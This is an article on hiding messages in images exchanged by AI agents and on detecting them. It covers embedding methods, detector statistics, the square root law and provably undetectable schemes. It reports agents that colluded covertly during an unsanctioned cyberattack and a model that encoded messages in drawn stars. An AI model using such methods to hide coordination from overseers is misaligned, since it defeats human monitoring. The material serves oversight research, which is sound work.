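# Detecting hidden messages in images exchanged by AI agents

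## How a message is hidden in an image, and what a detector looks for

Steganography hides a message so that an observer does not notice it. Steganalysis tests whether an object, here an image, carries a hidden message. Both have existed in digital form for about forty years, and for most of that time the people sending and receiving the messages were human. In 2010 the FBI arrested ten Russian spies near New York who had hidden messages in the pixels of harmless-looking pictures on public websites, according to Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*.

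AI agents could now exchange hidden messages in images. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as browsing or writing code, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Agents that work together send one another screenshots, charts and generated pictures. An overseer who looks at one of these images sees what it shows but may miss a message hidden in it.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. It is secret when the agents use steganography to communicate through hidden channels that look innocuous. The definition does not require any wish to deceive. Suppose an agent's objective combines a main goal, such as the return on a portfolio, with a side condition, such as not committing fraud, and includes a penalty for getting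 caught. If colluding raises the return and hiding it avoids the penalty, secret collusion scores higher than either honest work or open collusion, and ordinary optimisation may lead to it. The argument assumes that the hiding always works, so steganalysis would have to make it fail at least some of the time.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses the danger at greater length. It warns that many proposals for making AI safe use one system to check or oppose another, and so depend on the two not cooperating. It also concedes that most work on AI collusion was either speculative or confined to simple settings. That has since changed somewhat. In August 2026, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* described OpenAI agents that had coordinated during an unsanctioned cyberattack by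 leaving messages for one another in file names. No images were involved, but the case makes it harder to treat covert coordination between agents as purely theoretical.

### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons published the standard model of hidden communication in 1983. As *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis* (Böhme, 2010) retells it, two prisoners want to agree on an escape plan. They may write to each other, but a warden reads everything they send and will put both in solitary confinement if he learns of a plan or suspects one in a scrambled text. Encryption alone would therefore give them away, so they have to hide the plan inside a message that looks innocent.

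The story stood in for a classified problem. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to consider how the other's equipment might secretly send out forbidden data. Simmons found a channel in the part of a message that proves it is genuine, rather than in images. His paper *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* showed that the sender could give up some of these authentication bits and use them for covert text without changing the open message.

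The roles apply fairly well to AI agents. One agent is the sender and another is the receiver. The warden is anyone or anything that oversees the channel, such as a person, a monitoring program, another AI model, or some combination of these. The innocent object is the cover image. The hidden message is called the payload, and an image that carries one is called a stego image.

The key is the hardest role to carry over to AI agents. Steganographers, like cryptographers, usually assume that the warden knows the method, so secrecy depends on a key that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. Two agents may never have had a chance to agree on one in private. Motwani and colleagues list the minimum the pair needs as a set of possible payloads and ways to encode and decode them. Agents that have not settled these in advance might still make the same choices by reasoning about which ones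 stand out, much as two people who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station. Copies of the same model seem especially well placed to do this. But if two copies can reach a convention without a secret, a third copy run by the overseer can reach it too.

A passive warden only inspects images and raises an alarm, which is steganalysis proper. An active warden also alters images on the way, to damage any payload they might carry. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of wartime-style postal censors, who shifted the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" Motwani and colleagues add a distinction that the prison story lacks, between an overseer who sees only the channel and one who can also look inside the agents, and even simulate them.

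### Eight pixels and one letter

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a plain greyscale image, each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), stored as eight binary digits, or bits. The last bit, called the least significant bit, determines whether the number is odd or even, so changing it shifts the pixel by only one grey level. No one can see the difference between grey level 140 and grey level 141. Least-significant-bit embedding hides a payload by overwriting the last bits of the pixels with the payload's bits.

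The letter H, which is 01001000 in ASCII code, can be hidden in eight neighbouring pixels of a photograph, one bit per pixel. A pixel that carries a 0 must have an even value, and one that carries a 1 must have an odd value.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit of the letter H | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel before | 142 | 142 | 141 | 140 | 139 | 141 | 145 | 146 |
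| Pixel after | 142 | 143 | 140 | 140 | 139 | 140 | 144 | 146 |

Four of the eight pixels change, each by one level, and the other four already had the right last bit. On average, half the pixels will already match. The receiver needs to know which pixels to read and in what order, but does not need the original photograph. In better versions, the sender and receiver share a key, and a generator expands it into a long random-looking sequence that determines which pixels to use and in what order, scattering the payload over the image.

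Hiding one bit in each pixel uses an eighth of the data in an uncompressed greyscale image, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels could hold 125,000 bytes, the length of a short novel. A colour image has three numbers per pixel and could hold three times as much. But longer payloads need more changes to the image, which makes them easier to detect. Böhme estimated in 2010 that even the best methods could not securely hide more than about 1% of the size of the cover. That would still be 10,000 bytes for the greyscale picture above, and a coordination signal between agents might need only ten bytes.

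The payload leaves a trace because the changes follow a pattern. Overwriting a pixel's last bit can turn 140 into 141 or 141 into 140, but never 141 into 142. Suppose a photograph has 600 pixels at level 140 and 400 at level 141. A payload that fills the image, and whose bits are as random as encrypted text, will leave about 500 of each. The same levelling happens to every such pair (142 and 143, 144 and 145), and few natural photographs have pairs this even. The changes are invisible to the eye, but counting the pixels at each grey level exposes the payload. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025) gives this weakness as the reason designers moved to adaptive embedding, which assigns a penalty to changing each pixel and puts the payload in busy areas, such as foliage or gravel, rather than in clear sky.

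This advice suits photographs better than much of what agents exchange. Böhme points out that a good cover must contain something the warden cannot predict. The digits of π are useless as a cover, however many are sent, because the warden can recompute them. A chart on a white background or a screenshot of a known web page is much more predictable than a photograph of gravel. A background pixel at 254 stands out when its neighbours are all at 255, and an overseer who can render the same page again can compare the two files.

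That comparison is very powerful when the warden has the original cover. The payload goes undetected only if every bit happens to match what was already there, so Böhme gives the chance of detecting a payload of n bits as 1 − 2^(−n). For the eight bits of the letter H, that is 255 in 256. Most steganalysis deals with the harder case in which the warden has never seen the original.

Many images are sent as JPEG files, which do not store pixels directly. The encoder divides the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients, each measuring how much of a certain pattern of light and dark the block contains. It then rounds the coefficients coarsely, and most of those for fine patterns become zero. This rounding destroys a payload hidden in the last bits of pixels, a limitation noted in the documentation for *SteganographyInsert*, a ready-made hiding function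 by McLoone. Methods for JPEG files therefore change the rounded coefficients, for example by turning a 5 into a 4.

The embedding rate measures how full an image is. It is the number of payload bits per pixel when the message is hidden in pixels, and per non-zero coefficient when it is hidden in a JPEG file. File size is a misleading measure for JPEGs because one well-known method, F5, makes the file smaller the more it hides. If each block of a thousand-by-thousand-pixel JPEG had ten non-zero coefficients, a rate of 0.1 would mean one bit per block, or just under 2,000 bytes in all.

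### Where the payload sits

Everything so far concerns small changes to an existing image. Böhme calls this approach "modify with caution" and contrasts it with one in which the sender's software embeds the payload while generating the cover. Computer-generated images often depend on random numbers, for example to set the drift of fog or the position of particles. If the sender replaces those numbers with encrypted payload bits, which also look random, the stego image has no original to differ from.

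In 2010 Böhme thought this idea rather theoretical and knew of only one practical example, a low-bandwidth channel in animated backgrounds for video calls. He objected that people who suddenly began to exchange colourful fractals would attract attention for that alone. Image generators, which use random numbers to make every picture, have removed much of this objection because nobody finds it strange to receive a generated picture. Jois, Ruiz and Kaptchuk (2026) built a system called *Assemblage* that spreads a message over a set of AI-generated images on a public forum, from which the receiver collects and decodes them. It is meant for people who live under censorship, but anyone could use the technique. Jessica Fridrich, a leading researcher in both hiding and detection, told Quanta Magazine that "everything depends on what will be typical", and generated pictures may already be typical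 among AI agents.

A payload can also be encoded in what the picture depicts, using a content-level code. For *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, to draw pictures containing a message and let it choose the method. One result is a night scene in which each star's height gives a letter's place in the alphabet. Read from left to right, the stars spell out "The monster acts on the moonshine module". Anderson and Petitcolas described a literary counterpart in 1998, a short story in which the places named, and their order, carry the message. They noted that a censor could not remove it without reworking the plot. For the same reason, the stars should survive compression that would destroy a payload in the last bits of pixels. However, they hold much less data. The 34 letters come to about 160 bits, while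 the last bits of a modest image could hold a million.

Classical steganalysis developed around modified covers. Böhme restricts his account of the field to them because, he says, they dominated research on both hiding and detection. The resulting detectors look for the disturbance that embedding leaves in an image's fine statistics, and *Approximate Gaussian Mapping* holds that modification inevitably leaves some such trace. When the payload is in a generator's random choices, the detector has to tell generated images with a payload from generated images without one, and the difference may be very small or absent. The drawn stars give a detector even less to work with, because Fable 5.1 writes its pictures as drawing instructions, which a program turns into pixels, and every pixel is what the instructions call for, with no later modification.

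*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes a message's public meaning, which the overseer can extract, from a payload that only the colluding agents can interpret. A payload in the last bits of a holiday photograph has no connection with the public meaning, but in the night scene the payload is part of that meaning. The overseer sees all the stars and does not know that their heights matter. Judging whether the content is odd would help. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) calls this semantic steganalysis in its discussion of agents that hide messages in text. Even that may fail if no single message is odd. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports a form of collusion in which every statement is true and harmless and only the sequence carries the signal. Agents could do the same with pictures by choosing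 which of several ordinary photographs to send next.

### Two hypotheses and two errors

Whatever the hiding method, a detector must decide whether an image is a cover or a stego image. Nearly all detectors compute a score that is higher for more suspicious images and flag an image as stego if its score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate, α, is the share of cover images that the detector flags as stego. The miss rate, β, is the share of stego images that it passes as covers. Raising the threshold lowers α and raises β.

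The most common single-number measure of a detector's performance in this field is the average error, (α + β)/2, at the threshold where it is smallest. A detector that flags 100 of 1,000 covers and misses 300 of 1,000 stego images has α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and an average error of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Another summary, the AUC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of stego images caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen stego image scores higher than a randomly chosen cover, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. (Böhme and some others rescale it so that guessing is 0.) Theorists prefer the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of stego images is from that of covers and does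 not depend on any one detector.

An overseer can't judge from any of these numbers whether a detector is usable. The AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would set, and the average error treats both mistakes as equally bad and, in effect, assumes that half of all images carry a payload. Suppose instead that 100 images in a million carry one, and that α and β are both 5%, an average error that would look excellent in a publication. The detector catches 95 of the 100 stego images but also flags 49,995 innocent ones, so an investigator would open more than 500 files for each real find. For surveillance, the false-alarm rate at a fixed rate of detection is more informative. Böhme lists one such measure, the false-alarm rate at which the detector catches half of the stego images. Academics consider a hiding method broken as soon as some detector does better than guessing, but an overseer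 needs a detector that does much better than that.

An imperfect detector can still change the incentives that Motwani and colleagues describe. Suppose collusion brings a gain G, and every flagged image brings the agent a penalty P, deserved or not. An honest agent then loses αP on average and a colluding one loses (1 − β)P, so collusion through a single image is worthwhile only if G is greater than (1 − α − β)P. With the average error of 0.2 from the example above, 1 − α − β is 0.6, and a penalty of twice the gain makes collusion unprofitable. At an average error of 0.5 it is zero, and no penalty deters collusion. This simple calculation assumes that penalties influence the agent's behaviour at all, which is far from certain.

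Agents also send many images, and evidence can build up across them. Böhme describes Andrew Ker's work on pooled steganalysis, in which the warden asks whether any image in a set carries a payload. This is often the more natural question for an overseer, who must make a decision about the agent rather than one file. The sender can respond by choosing how to spread the payload over the set.

### Detecting, reading, and who the message is for

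Steganalysis aims to show that a payload exists. Reading the payload is a separate and usually harder task, because a careful sender encrypts it before embedding it. If the payload has no recognisable structure, a warden who tries keys one by one cannot tell which is right, although Böhme mentions work by Fridrich and colleagues that uses a detector's output to narrow down the likely keys. An overseer may therefore know that an image almost certainly carries something but not know what it is. The payload might be innocent, since publishers use closely related techniques to hide copyright marks and serial numbers in images, and detecting such a mark is not a false positive.

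With content-level codes, reading the message tends to come before detecting it. No statistic marks the night scene as suspicious, and the best evidence that it holds a message is that someone has read one. Kezin and colleagues tested whether messages could be read by giving each picture to a new instance of the model and asking whether there was a message and, if so, what it was.

Two agents that hide messages in images cooperate, so they can share a key, keep the payload tiny and wait for a suitable cover image. An outsider who plants an instruction in an image for an agent to come across, for example on a web page, has no cooperation from that agent. The instruction has to work on a model that holds no key and isn't looking for it. This limits how well the outsider can hide it, because an overseer who shows the same image to the same model has a fair chance of seeing the same effect. Such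 planted instructions have been found in practice, and they are more a security problem than a collusion problem.

The distinction between planted instructions and messages that depend on a shared key is not always clear. Anderson distinguishes misbehaviour that spreads from agent to agent from misbehaviour that some feature of a shared environment sets off in many agents at once. One of his examples of such a feature is a backdoor trigger, a cue that someone has earlier tied to a hidden behaviour in the model. An image containing a trigger comes from outside, like a planted instruction, but it works as if sender and receiver shared a key. The overseer's copy of the model would react to the trigger only if it had the same backdoor.

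## Theory: how much can be hidden before it shows

A better detector may catch a hiding method that every current detector misses, so experiments cannot show how much a sender can safely hide in an image. Theorists instead work out how well the best possible detector could do. Their main result is that the amount a sender can safely hide grows much more slowly than the size of the images, unless the sender can imitate innocent images exactly.

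### Cachin's definition of security

Christian Cachin proposed the field's standard definition of security in 1998 and published a fuller version in 2004. He treated the warden's task as a choice between two probability distributions. P_C gives the probability of each possible image among covers, and P_S gives its probability among stego images. The KL divergence between them is

D = Σ P_C(x) ln(P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

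where the sum runs over all possible images x. The logarithm measures how much likelier an image is as a cover than as a stego image, and D is its average over covers. A hiding method is ε-secure if D is at most ε. It is perfectly secure if D is zero, because the two distributions are then identical and the warden has nothing to go on.

For example, suppose an image has only one bit, which is 1 in half of all covers and in 60% of stego images. Then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02.

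D depends only on how often agents send each image, not on how the image looks. It may be large even if the payload is invisible, and it is zero for a strange drawing if innocent agents send equally strange drawings just as often. D therefore depends heavily on which images the warden treats as covers. *Style as Cover* (2026) hides a payload while redrawing an image in the style of another. Comparing the result with the original image helps the warden little, because restyling changes the whole image even without a payload. He has to compare it with what the same restyling produces when there is no payload, and his accuracy can exceed 50% only to the extent that the distributions of restyled images with and without payloads differ.

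Cachin also gave a looser definition for long sequences, under which a method is perfectly secure if D divided by the length of the sequence tends to zero. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008), call this use of the term misleading. D itself can still grow without limit, and the warden's error then tends to zero. The total D therefore matters when agents send images for months.

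### A limit on every detector

Any detector, from a simple count to a neural network, ends up flagging some set A of images and passing the rest. Its false-alarm rate α is P_C(A), the probability that a cover falls in the set, and its miss rate β is 1 − P_S(A). Adding the two gives

α + β = 1 − (P_S(A) − P_C(A)).

The best detector flags the set for which the difference in brackets is largest. This largest difference is the total variation distance, V, so no detector can have an average error below ½(1 − V). *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Steganography in Multimedia* (2022) applies this limit from the sender's side. A sender who does not know which detector the warden uses has to plan for the best one.

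V is awkward to compute for a whole image because it does not add up pixel by pixel. D does, if the pixels are independent, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality connects the two: V is at most √(D/2). It follows that

average error ≥ ½(1 − √(D/2)).

For D = 0.02, the square root is 0.1, so any detector has an average error of at least 0.45. The one-bit image comes very close to this limit. A warden who flags it whenever the bit is 1 has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 and a miss rate of 0.4, which average 0.45.

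An overseer who can afford few false alarms does worse still. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, a talk on the theory, uses the fact that no processing of an image can increase the divergence. A detector reduces the image to a yes or a no, so the divergence between its answers on covers and its answers on stego images is also at most D:

α ln(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) ≤ D.

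With D = 0.02, a detector that never raises a false alarm must miss at least 98% of stego images. A detector that wrongly flags one cover image in a thousand can catch at most about 2.4% of stego images.

A small D guarantees that every detector does badly, but a large D does not guarantee that anyone has a good one. Testing particular detectors can't show that every detector does badly. *Cover-Parameterised Multichannel Hybrid Steganography* (2025) notes that V equals 1 − 2P, where P is the average error of the best possible detector. The paper's three detectors were close to guessing at an embedding rate of 0.1, but a fourth might have done better, so this result can't establish that V was small.

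### The square root law

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so nobody can calculate D for a real one. Theorists can still work out how D depends on the size of the image and the number of changes made to it. In 1996, Ross Anderson, co-author of *On The Limits of Steganography*, guessed that the sender can alter a smaller share of the material when the warden sees more of it, because the warden can then estimate its statistics better. Ker says his own experiments suggested the same in 2004. He conjectured a square root relationship in 2005 and proved a first version in 2006.

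The derivation for a simple case is short. Take an image of n independent pixels, and let r be the change rate, the share of pixels that the sender changes. D for the image is n times D for one pixel. The divergence for one pixel is zero when r is zero and can never be negative, so r = 0 is the lowest point of the curve, and the curve is flat there. For small r the part proportional to r therefore vanishes, and the part proportional to r² dominates:

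D ≈ n r² I / 2.

I is the Fisher information per pixel, which measures how strongly embedding affects the pixel's statistics. The number of changes is k = rn, so D ≈ k²I/(2n). To keep D fixed, a sender can make √(2Dn/I) changes, a number that grows as √n.

With I = 1 and D = 0.02, an image of one million pixels allows 200 changes, and an image of four million allows 400. If the sender kept the same rate of changes per pixel and made 800 changes in the larger image, D would rise to 0.08 and the lower limit on the average error would fall from 0.45 to 0.40.

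Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Jessica Fridrich, works through covers made of independent bits. A cover bit is 1 with probability p, and a bit that the sender overwrites is 1 with probability q. The Fisher information is then (p − q)²/(p(1 − p)). An encrypted payload has as many ones as zeros, so q is 0.5, and I is 1 if about 15% of the cover bits are ones. (Here every overwritten bit counts as a change, even if it already had the right value.)

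In this case the warden can count the ones. Without a payload, the count in a million bits typically varies by about 354 from one cover to the next. Overwriting 200 bits raises it by about 71 on average, well within the natural variation. With four million bits, the variation only doubles, to 707, so the sender can only double the number of changes without becoming easier to detect. If the number of changes grows faster than this as covers get larger, the shift will eventually stand out.

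Filler's theorem states this as a limit for ever larger covers. If the number of changes grows faster than √n, the warden can make both error rates as small as he likes. If it grows more slowly than √n, D tends to zero and every detector approaches random guessing. If it grows in proportion to √n, D stays below a constant that depends on the proportion.

Filler also derives the performance of the best detector when the change rate is small and n is large. Its score follows one bell curve on covers and another on stego images, with means √(nr²I) standard deviations apart. For a million pixels and I = 1, this gives the following figures.

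| Changes | D | Average error is at least | Average error of the best detector | Stego images caught at one false alarm in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 4,000 | 8 | 0 | 0.02 | 82% |

With 2,000 pixels changed, or one in 500, the general bound is uninformative, but the best detector still makes errors. An overseer using it with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would miss 86% of the stego images.

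Experiments with real images and detectors support the law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested it by varying the payload and cover size under four detection methods, and found close agreement. Filler reprints one of the results, for JPEG images with roughly 16,000 to 250,000 non-zero coefficients. The largest payload that kept a detector's average error at a fixed level grew as the number of coefficients to the power 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the error level. The power would be 0.5 under an exact square root law and 1 if the payload grew in proportion to the cover.

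### More bits than changes

The law limits the number of changes, but a change can carry more than one bit if the sender and receiver use a code in which the choice of pixel also conveys information.

Suppose the sender and receiver number seven pixels from 1 to 7 in binary. The receiver takes the numbers of the pixels whose last bit is 1 and adds them in binary without carrying. If these are pixels 1, 4 and 6, the receiver adds 001, 100 and 110 and gets 011. To send 101 instead, the sender flips the last bit of pixel 6, because 011 and 101 differ by 110, which is 6 in binary. The sender can produce any three-bit result by changing at most one of the seven pixels. With 15 pixels, at most one change is needed to send four bits, and with about a million pixels, at most one change is needed to send 20.

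This adds a factor of log n to the law, so with the best possible code, √n changes carry a number of bits proportional to √n log n. The 200 changes in a million-pixel image can be arranged in so many ways that choosing one arrangement conveys about 2,700 bits, or 340 bytes. For 400 changes in four million pixels, the figure is about 5,900 bits, slightly more than double. The payload still shrinks as a share of the image as the image grows.

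*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes the logarithmic factor to the absence of noise between sender and receiver. Covert radio, which is subject to noise, follows a square root law without that factor. The paper also cites a scheme that achieves √n bits when a warden adds random noise to the stego object. A warden who slightly alters every image may therefore remove much of the gain from coding, even if he detects nothing.

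### What the law assumes about covers and keys

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so a model that treats pixels as independent is a poor one. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the proof to Markov covers, in which each pixel depends on the one before it and the influence of any pixel fades quickly with distance. The warden now counts pairs of neighbouring values instead of single values, but the square root law still holds because distant parts of the image provide almost independent evidence. Ker conjectured that the same is true of two-dimensional images in which influence fades quickly. In *The square root law of steganography* (2017), he described the law as a robust rule of thumb.

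The theorem also requires that embedding changes the statistics of the covers. If pixels were independent and grey levels that differ only in their last bit were equally common, overwriting last bits would leave no trace and the law would not apply, but photographs do not meet these conditions.

For any particular image, the constant in front of the square root matters as much as the root itself. According to *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), the law shows that a cover four times as large allows twice the payload, but not how much payload the original cover allows. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023), which crops images to different sizes to study detection by deep learning, starts with a payload formula proportional to √n log n but warns that it can't be used as it stands, because smooth covers are much less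 secure than textured ones.

This makes it harder for agents to hide messages in charts and screenshots. In Filler's example, the sender could overwrite 200 bits if 15% of the cover bits were ones. If one bit in a thousand were a one, *I* would be about 249 and the sender could overwrite only about 13. If the covers contained no ones, a single one would reveal the payload. Filler excludes this case from the theorem because the detector is trivial.

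The derivation also assumes that the warden does not know which pixels the sender used. Ker showed that the square root law holds only if the secret key that selects those pixels grows at least in proportion to the payload. A shorter key allows too few possible sets of pixels, which the warden can exploit. In the extreme case, he knows the set and tests only those pixels, so the rest of the image no longer helps hide the message. Each overwritten bit in the running example would then add about 0.28 to D, and eight would push it above 2.

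That condition is a problem for AI agents. If two copies of a model choose the same pixels by similar reasoning, an overseer who runs a third copy can find those pixels too. The two copies can therefore probably hide far less than the square root law allows, at least by this kind of modification.

### Many images

Divergences add up across independent images just as they do across pixels. If an agent makes 200 changes in each of 100 images of a million pixels, D is 0.02 for each image and 2 for the set. The lower limit on the average error for the whole set is then ½(1 − √1) = 0, so the bound no longer guarantees any detection error. To keep D at 0.02 for the whole set, the agent can make only 20 changes per image, or 2,000 in total.

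Ker calls the sender's task of spreading a message across many images batch steganography, and the warden's task of examining those images together pooled steganalysis. The total amount the sender can hide without being detected grows with the square root of the number of images, so the amount per image shrinks as more images are used.

| Images | Changes in the whole set | Changes per image |
|---|---|---|
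| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.2 |

Suppose an agent sends another agent a screenshot every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. At 200 changes per image, D reaches 2 in under 17 minutes. To keep D at 0.02 for the whole day, the agent can make only about two changes per image. Over 100 days with the same limit on D, it can make only ten times as many changes in total as in one day. If the agent doesn't know when the exchange will end, it has to hide less and less in each image, because any fixed number of changes per image would eventually push D past 0.02.

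But the law hardly limits short messages, such as those agreeing on a time or a price. With ideal coding, a ten-byte coordination signal takes five changes in a million-pixel image, which gives a D of about 0.00001. An agent could hide a new signal of that length in every screenshot for more than four hours before D reached 0.02, and for 18 days before it reached 2. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers a much larger leak, in which an AI system smuggles out the numbers that make up a model. With these covers, leaking 100 gigabytes at a D of 0.02 would take about 10^16 images, so the law is a serious obstacle to stealing large files.

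Pooling also requires the warden to have a very accurate model of images without hidden messages. At two changes per image, each image contributes only 0.000002 to D, and he can use evidence that weak only if his model is similarly precise. Any error in the model also accumulates over thousands of images and eventually makes honest agents look suspicious. In 2010, Ker listed detectors with an imperfect model of covers among the problems still to be studied.

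Ker also described the contest over how to spread a payload as a game with no single best strategy. The warden should average the evidence over all images if the sender always spreads the payload evenly, but look for the most suspicious images if the sender always concentrates it in a few. Either side can gain by changing its strategy once it knows the other's, so both may have to choose at random. When Ker gave his talk, only a few special cases had been solved, and he knew of no good general way to pool the evidence.

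Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies Cachin's framework to agents that belong to different organisations. The colluders hide payloads in their messages, tool calls and timing, and try to maximise the bits sent per round while keeping the divergence below a chosen limit. The monitor cannot inspect other organisations' models and may see only some of the traffic. If the images are independent and it sees one in ten, it collects only a tenth of the divergence. Ghanem warns that current methods would largely miss a payload spread over several sessions, as one would expect if each session is judged alone.

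He also predicts a covert bitrate below which such a monitor does no better than chance. That can be roughly true for a record of limited length, but under the square root law, an imperfect sender has no safe bitrate above zero over an unlimited record. An overseer's advantage therefore grows with time if they keep old traffic and can link it to the same agents.

### When the payload can grow with the image

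If the sender can match the distribution of covers exactly, however, D stays at zero no matter how many images the sender adds, and the safe payload grows in proportion to n. Wang and Moulin proved this for covers made of independent elements with a known distribution. They required the stego image to have exactly the same distribution as the cover, limited the visible distortion, and showed that the sender can still hide more than zero bits per element. If all cover values are equally likely and the measure of distortion is suitably symmetric, requiring perfect security does not reduce the number of bits the sender can hide.

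The limit is then the entropy of the covers, which measures in bits how unpredictable they are. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives this limit for any scheme that is perfectly secret and always decodes correctly, and *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows how to approach it for sources with a limited memory. In the example with 15% ones, the entropy is about 0.6 bits per pixel. A sender with exact knowledge who is free to change any pixel could hide almost 600,000 bits in a million pixels, compared with 2,700 for the sender who makes 200 changes.

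The method in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* also needs no shared secret. If the payload looks random, a warden who knows the method can extract it from a stego image, but he would get equally random-looking bits from a cover. Lacking a private key, a serious handicap under the square root law, may therefore matter much less to a sender with exact knowledge.

Exact knowledge is not realistic for photographs. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argued in 2009 that nobody was likely ever to build a perfectly secure system for complex covers such as digital media. Ker asked how anyone could know that a real system was perfectly secure.

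In *Subset Selection Circumvents the Square Root Law* (2010), Scott Craver and Jun Yu objected that a sender can escape the law without such knowledge by embedding only in a part of the cover that already looks like payload. In the running example, a million cover bits contain about 146,000 ones. The sender picks these and an equal number of zeros, and replaces them with encrypted bits arranged to contain as many ones as zeros. The total number of ones does not change, and the payload grows in proportion to n. With suitable codes, the receiver can read the message without knowing which bits the sender picked. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* explains that steganography can break its square root law because the sender can rewrite the cover.

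The objection is correct for independent bits, where a warden can use only the count of ones. It shows that Filler's theorem assumes the sender treats every pixel by the same rule, whatever the rest of the image contains. It helps the sender much less with real photographs, because the sender would also have to preserve the frequencies of pairs, triples and larger groups of pixels, and the warden needs to find only one statistic that the sender overlooked. Filler likewise expects more complex statistics to expose methods that preserve his own Markov model.

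*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* overstates the square root law by calling it valid for any steganographic approach. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt". Some results have hidden capacity growing with the square root of the cover size and others in proportion to it, and the paper attributes this conflict largely to a disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic.

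Image generators have changed that disagreement. A photograph's distribution is unknown, but the sender of a generated picture may have the program that produced it. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If the total divergence is fixed above zero, the payload grows as √n, and if the divergence is zero, the payload is limited by the entropy of the generator's output. Many generators start from an array of 4 × 64 × 64 random numbers. Hiding one bit in each would give 2,048 bytes per picture, and if the divergence were zero, an agent could send any number of such pictures without adding to the evidence against it.

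The square root law applies again when a hiding scheme is even slightly imperfect. *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (2025) attacks a scheme for generated images that ordinary image detectors had missed. Its detector recovers the starting numbers and tests how they vary together, whereas earlier tests examined them one at a time. The test gives each picture a likelihood ratio, so a warden can easily combine the results over a batch.

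## Theory: hiding methods proved undetectable

The square root law does not apply to a sender whose stego images follow exactly the same distribution as innocent ones. Cryptographers have been designing schemes of this kind since the early 2000s, and some now run on ordinary image generators. Each comes with a proof that no detector, or at least none that is computationally feasible, does better than guessing. If the proof is correct, a better detector won't help the overseer, but checking whether the sender meets the proof's assumptions can. An AI agent that gets its images from someone else's image generator fails to meet several of them.

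### Drawing until an image fits

The oldest of these schemes picks a suitable image and leaves it unaltered. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) assume that the sender can draw any number of fresh, innocent images from the distribution an honest sender would use. The sender doesn't need a description of that distribution, so it would be enough, for example, to be able to keep photographing the same street.

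The sender and receiver share a secret key, which defines a function that labels every possible image 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the labels look random. To send a bit, the sender draws images until one has that bit as its label, then sends that image. The function includes a counter that changes with each bit, so every image gets a fresh label. The receiver computes the label of each image that arrives to recover the payload. The sender needs about two draws per bit. It stops after a fixed number of draws even if no label matches, so some bits arrive wrong, and an error-correcting code repairs them.

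Each image is one that an honest sender could have sent, so an overseer who examines a single image has nothing to find. But the images must vary. Hopper and colleagues require that each possible image be drawn less than half the time, which rules out a screenshot that would be identical from every honest agent.

Security is defined by a game. The warden may draw innocent images for himself and may even choose the secret message. He is then given a machine that either hides his message in images or ignores it and sends the same number of ordinary images, and he must decide which it is doing. His advantage is the difference between how often he reports a hidden message when there is one and how often he does so when there isn't, so his average error is ½(1 − advantage). The scheme is secure if no warden with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage. This is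 weaker than Cachin's perfect security, which holds however much computing time the warden has. A warden with unlimited time could try every key until one produced a sensible message, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values.

The proof shows that a warden who can detect the hidden messages can also break the cryptographic function that produces the labels. If the labels were truly random, the images sent would be distributed exactly like innocent ones. A warden who notices any difference has therefore detected that the labels are not truly random, which counts as breaking the function. In the journal version, Hopper and colleagues show that secure steganography requires both cryptography of this kind and the ability to draw from the channel.

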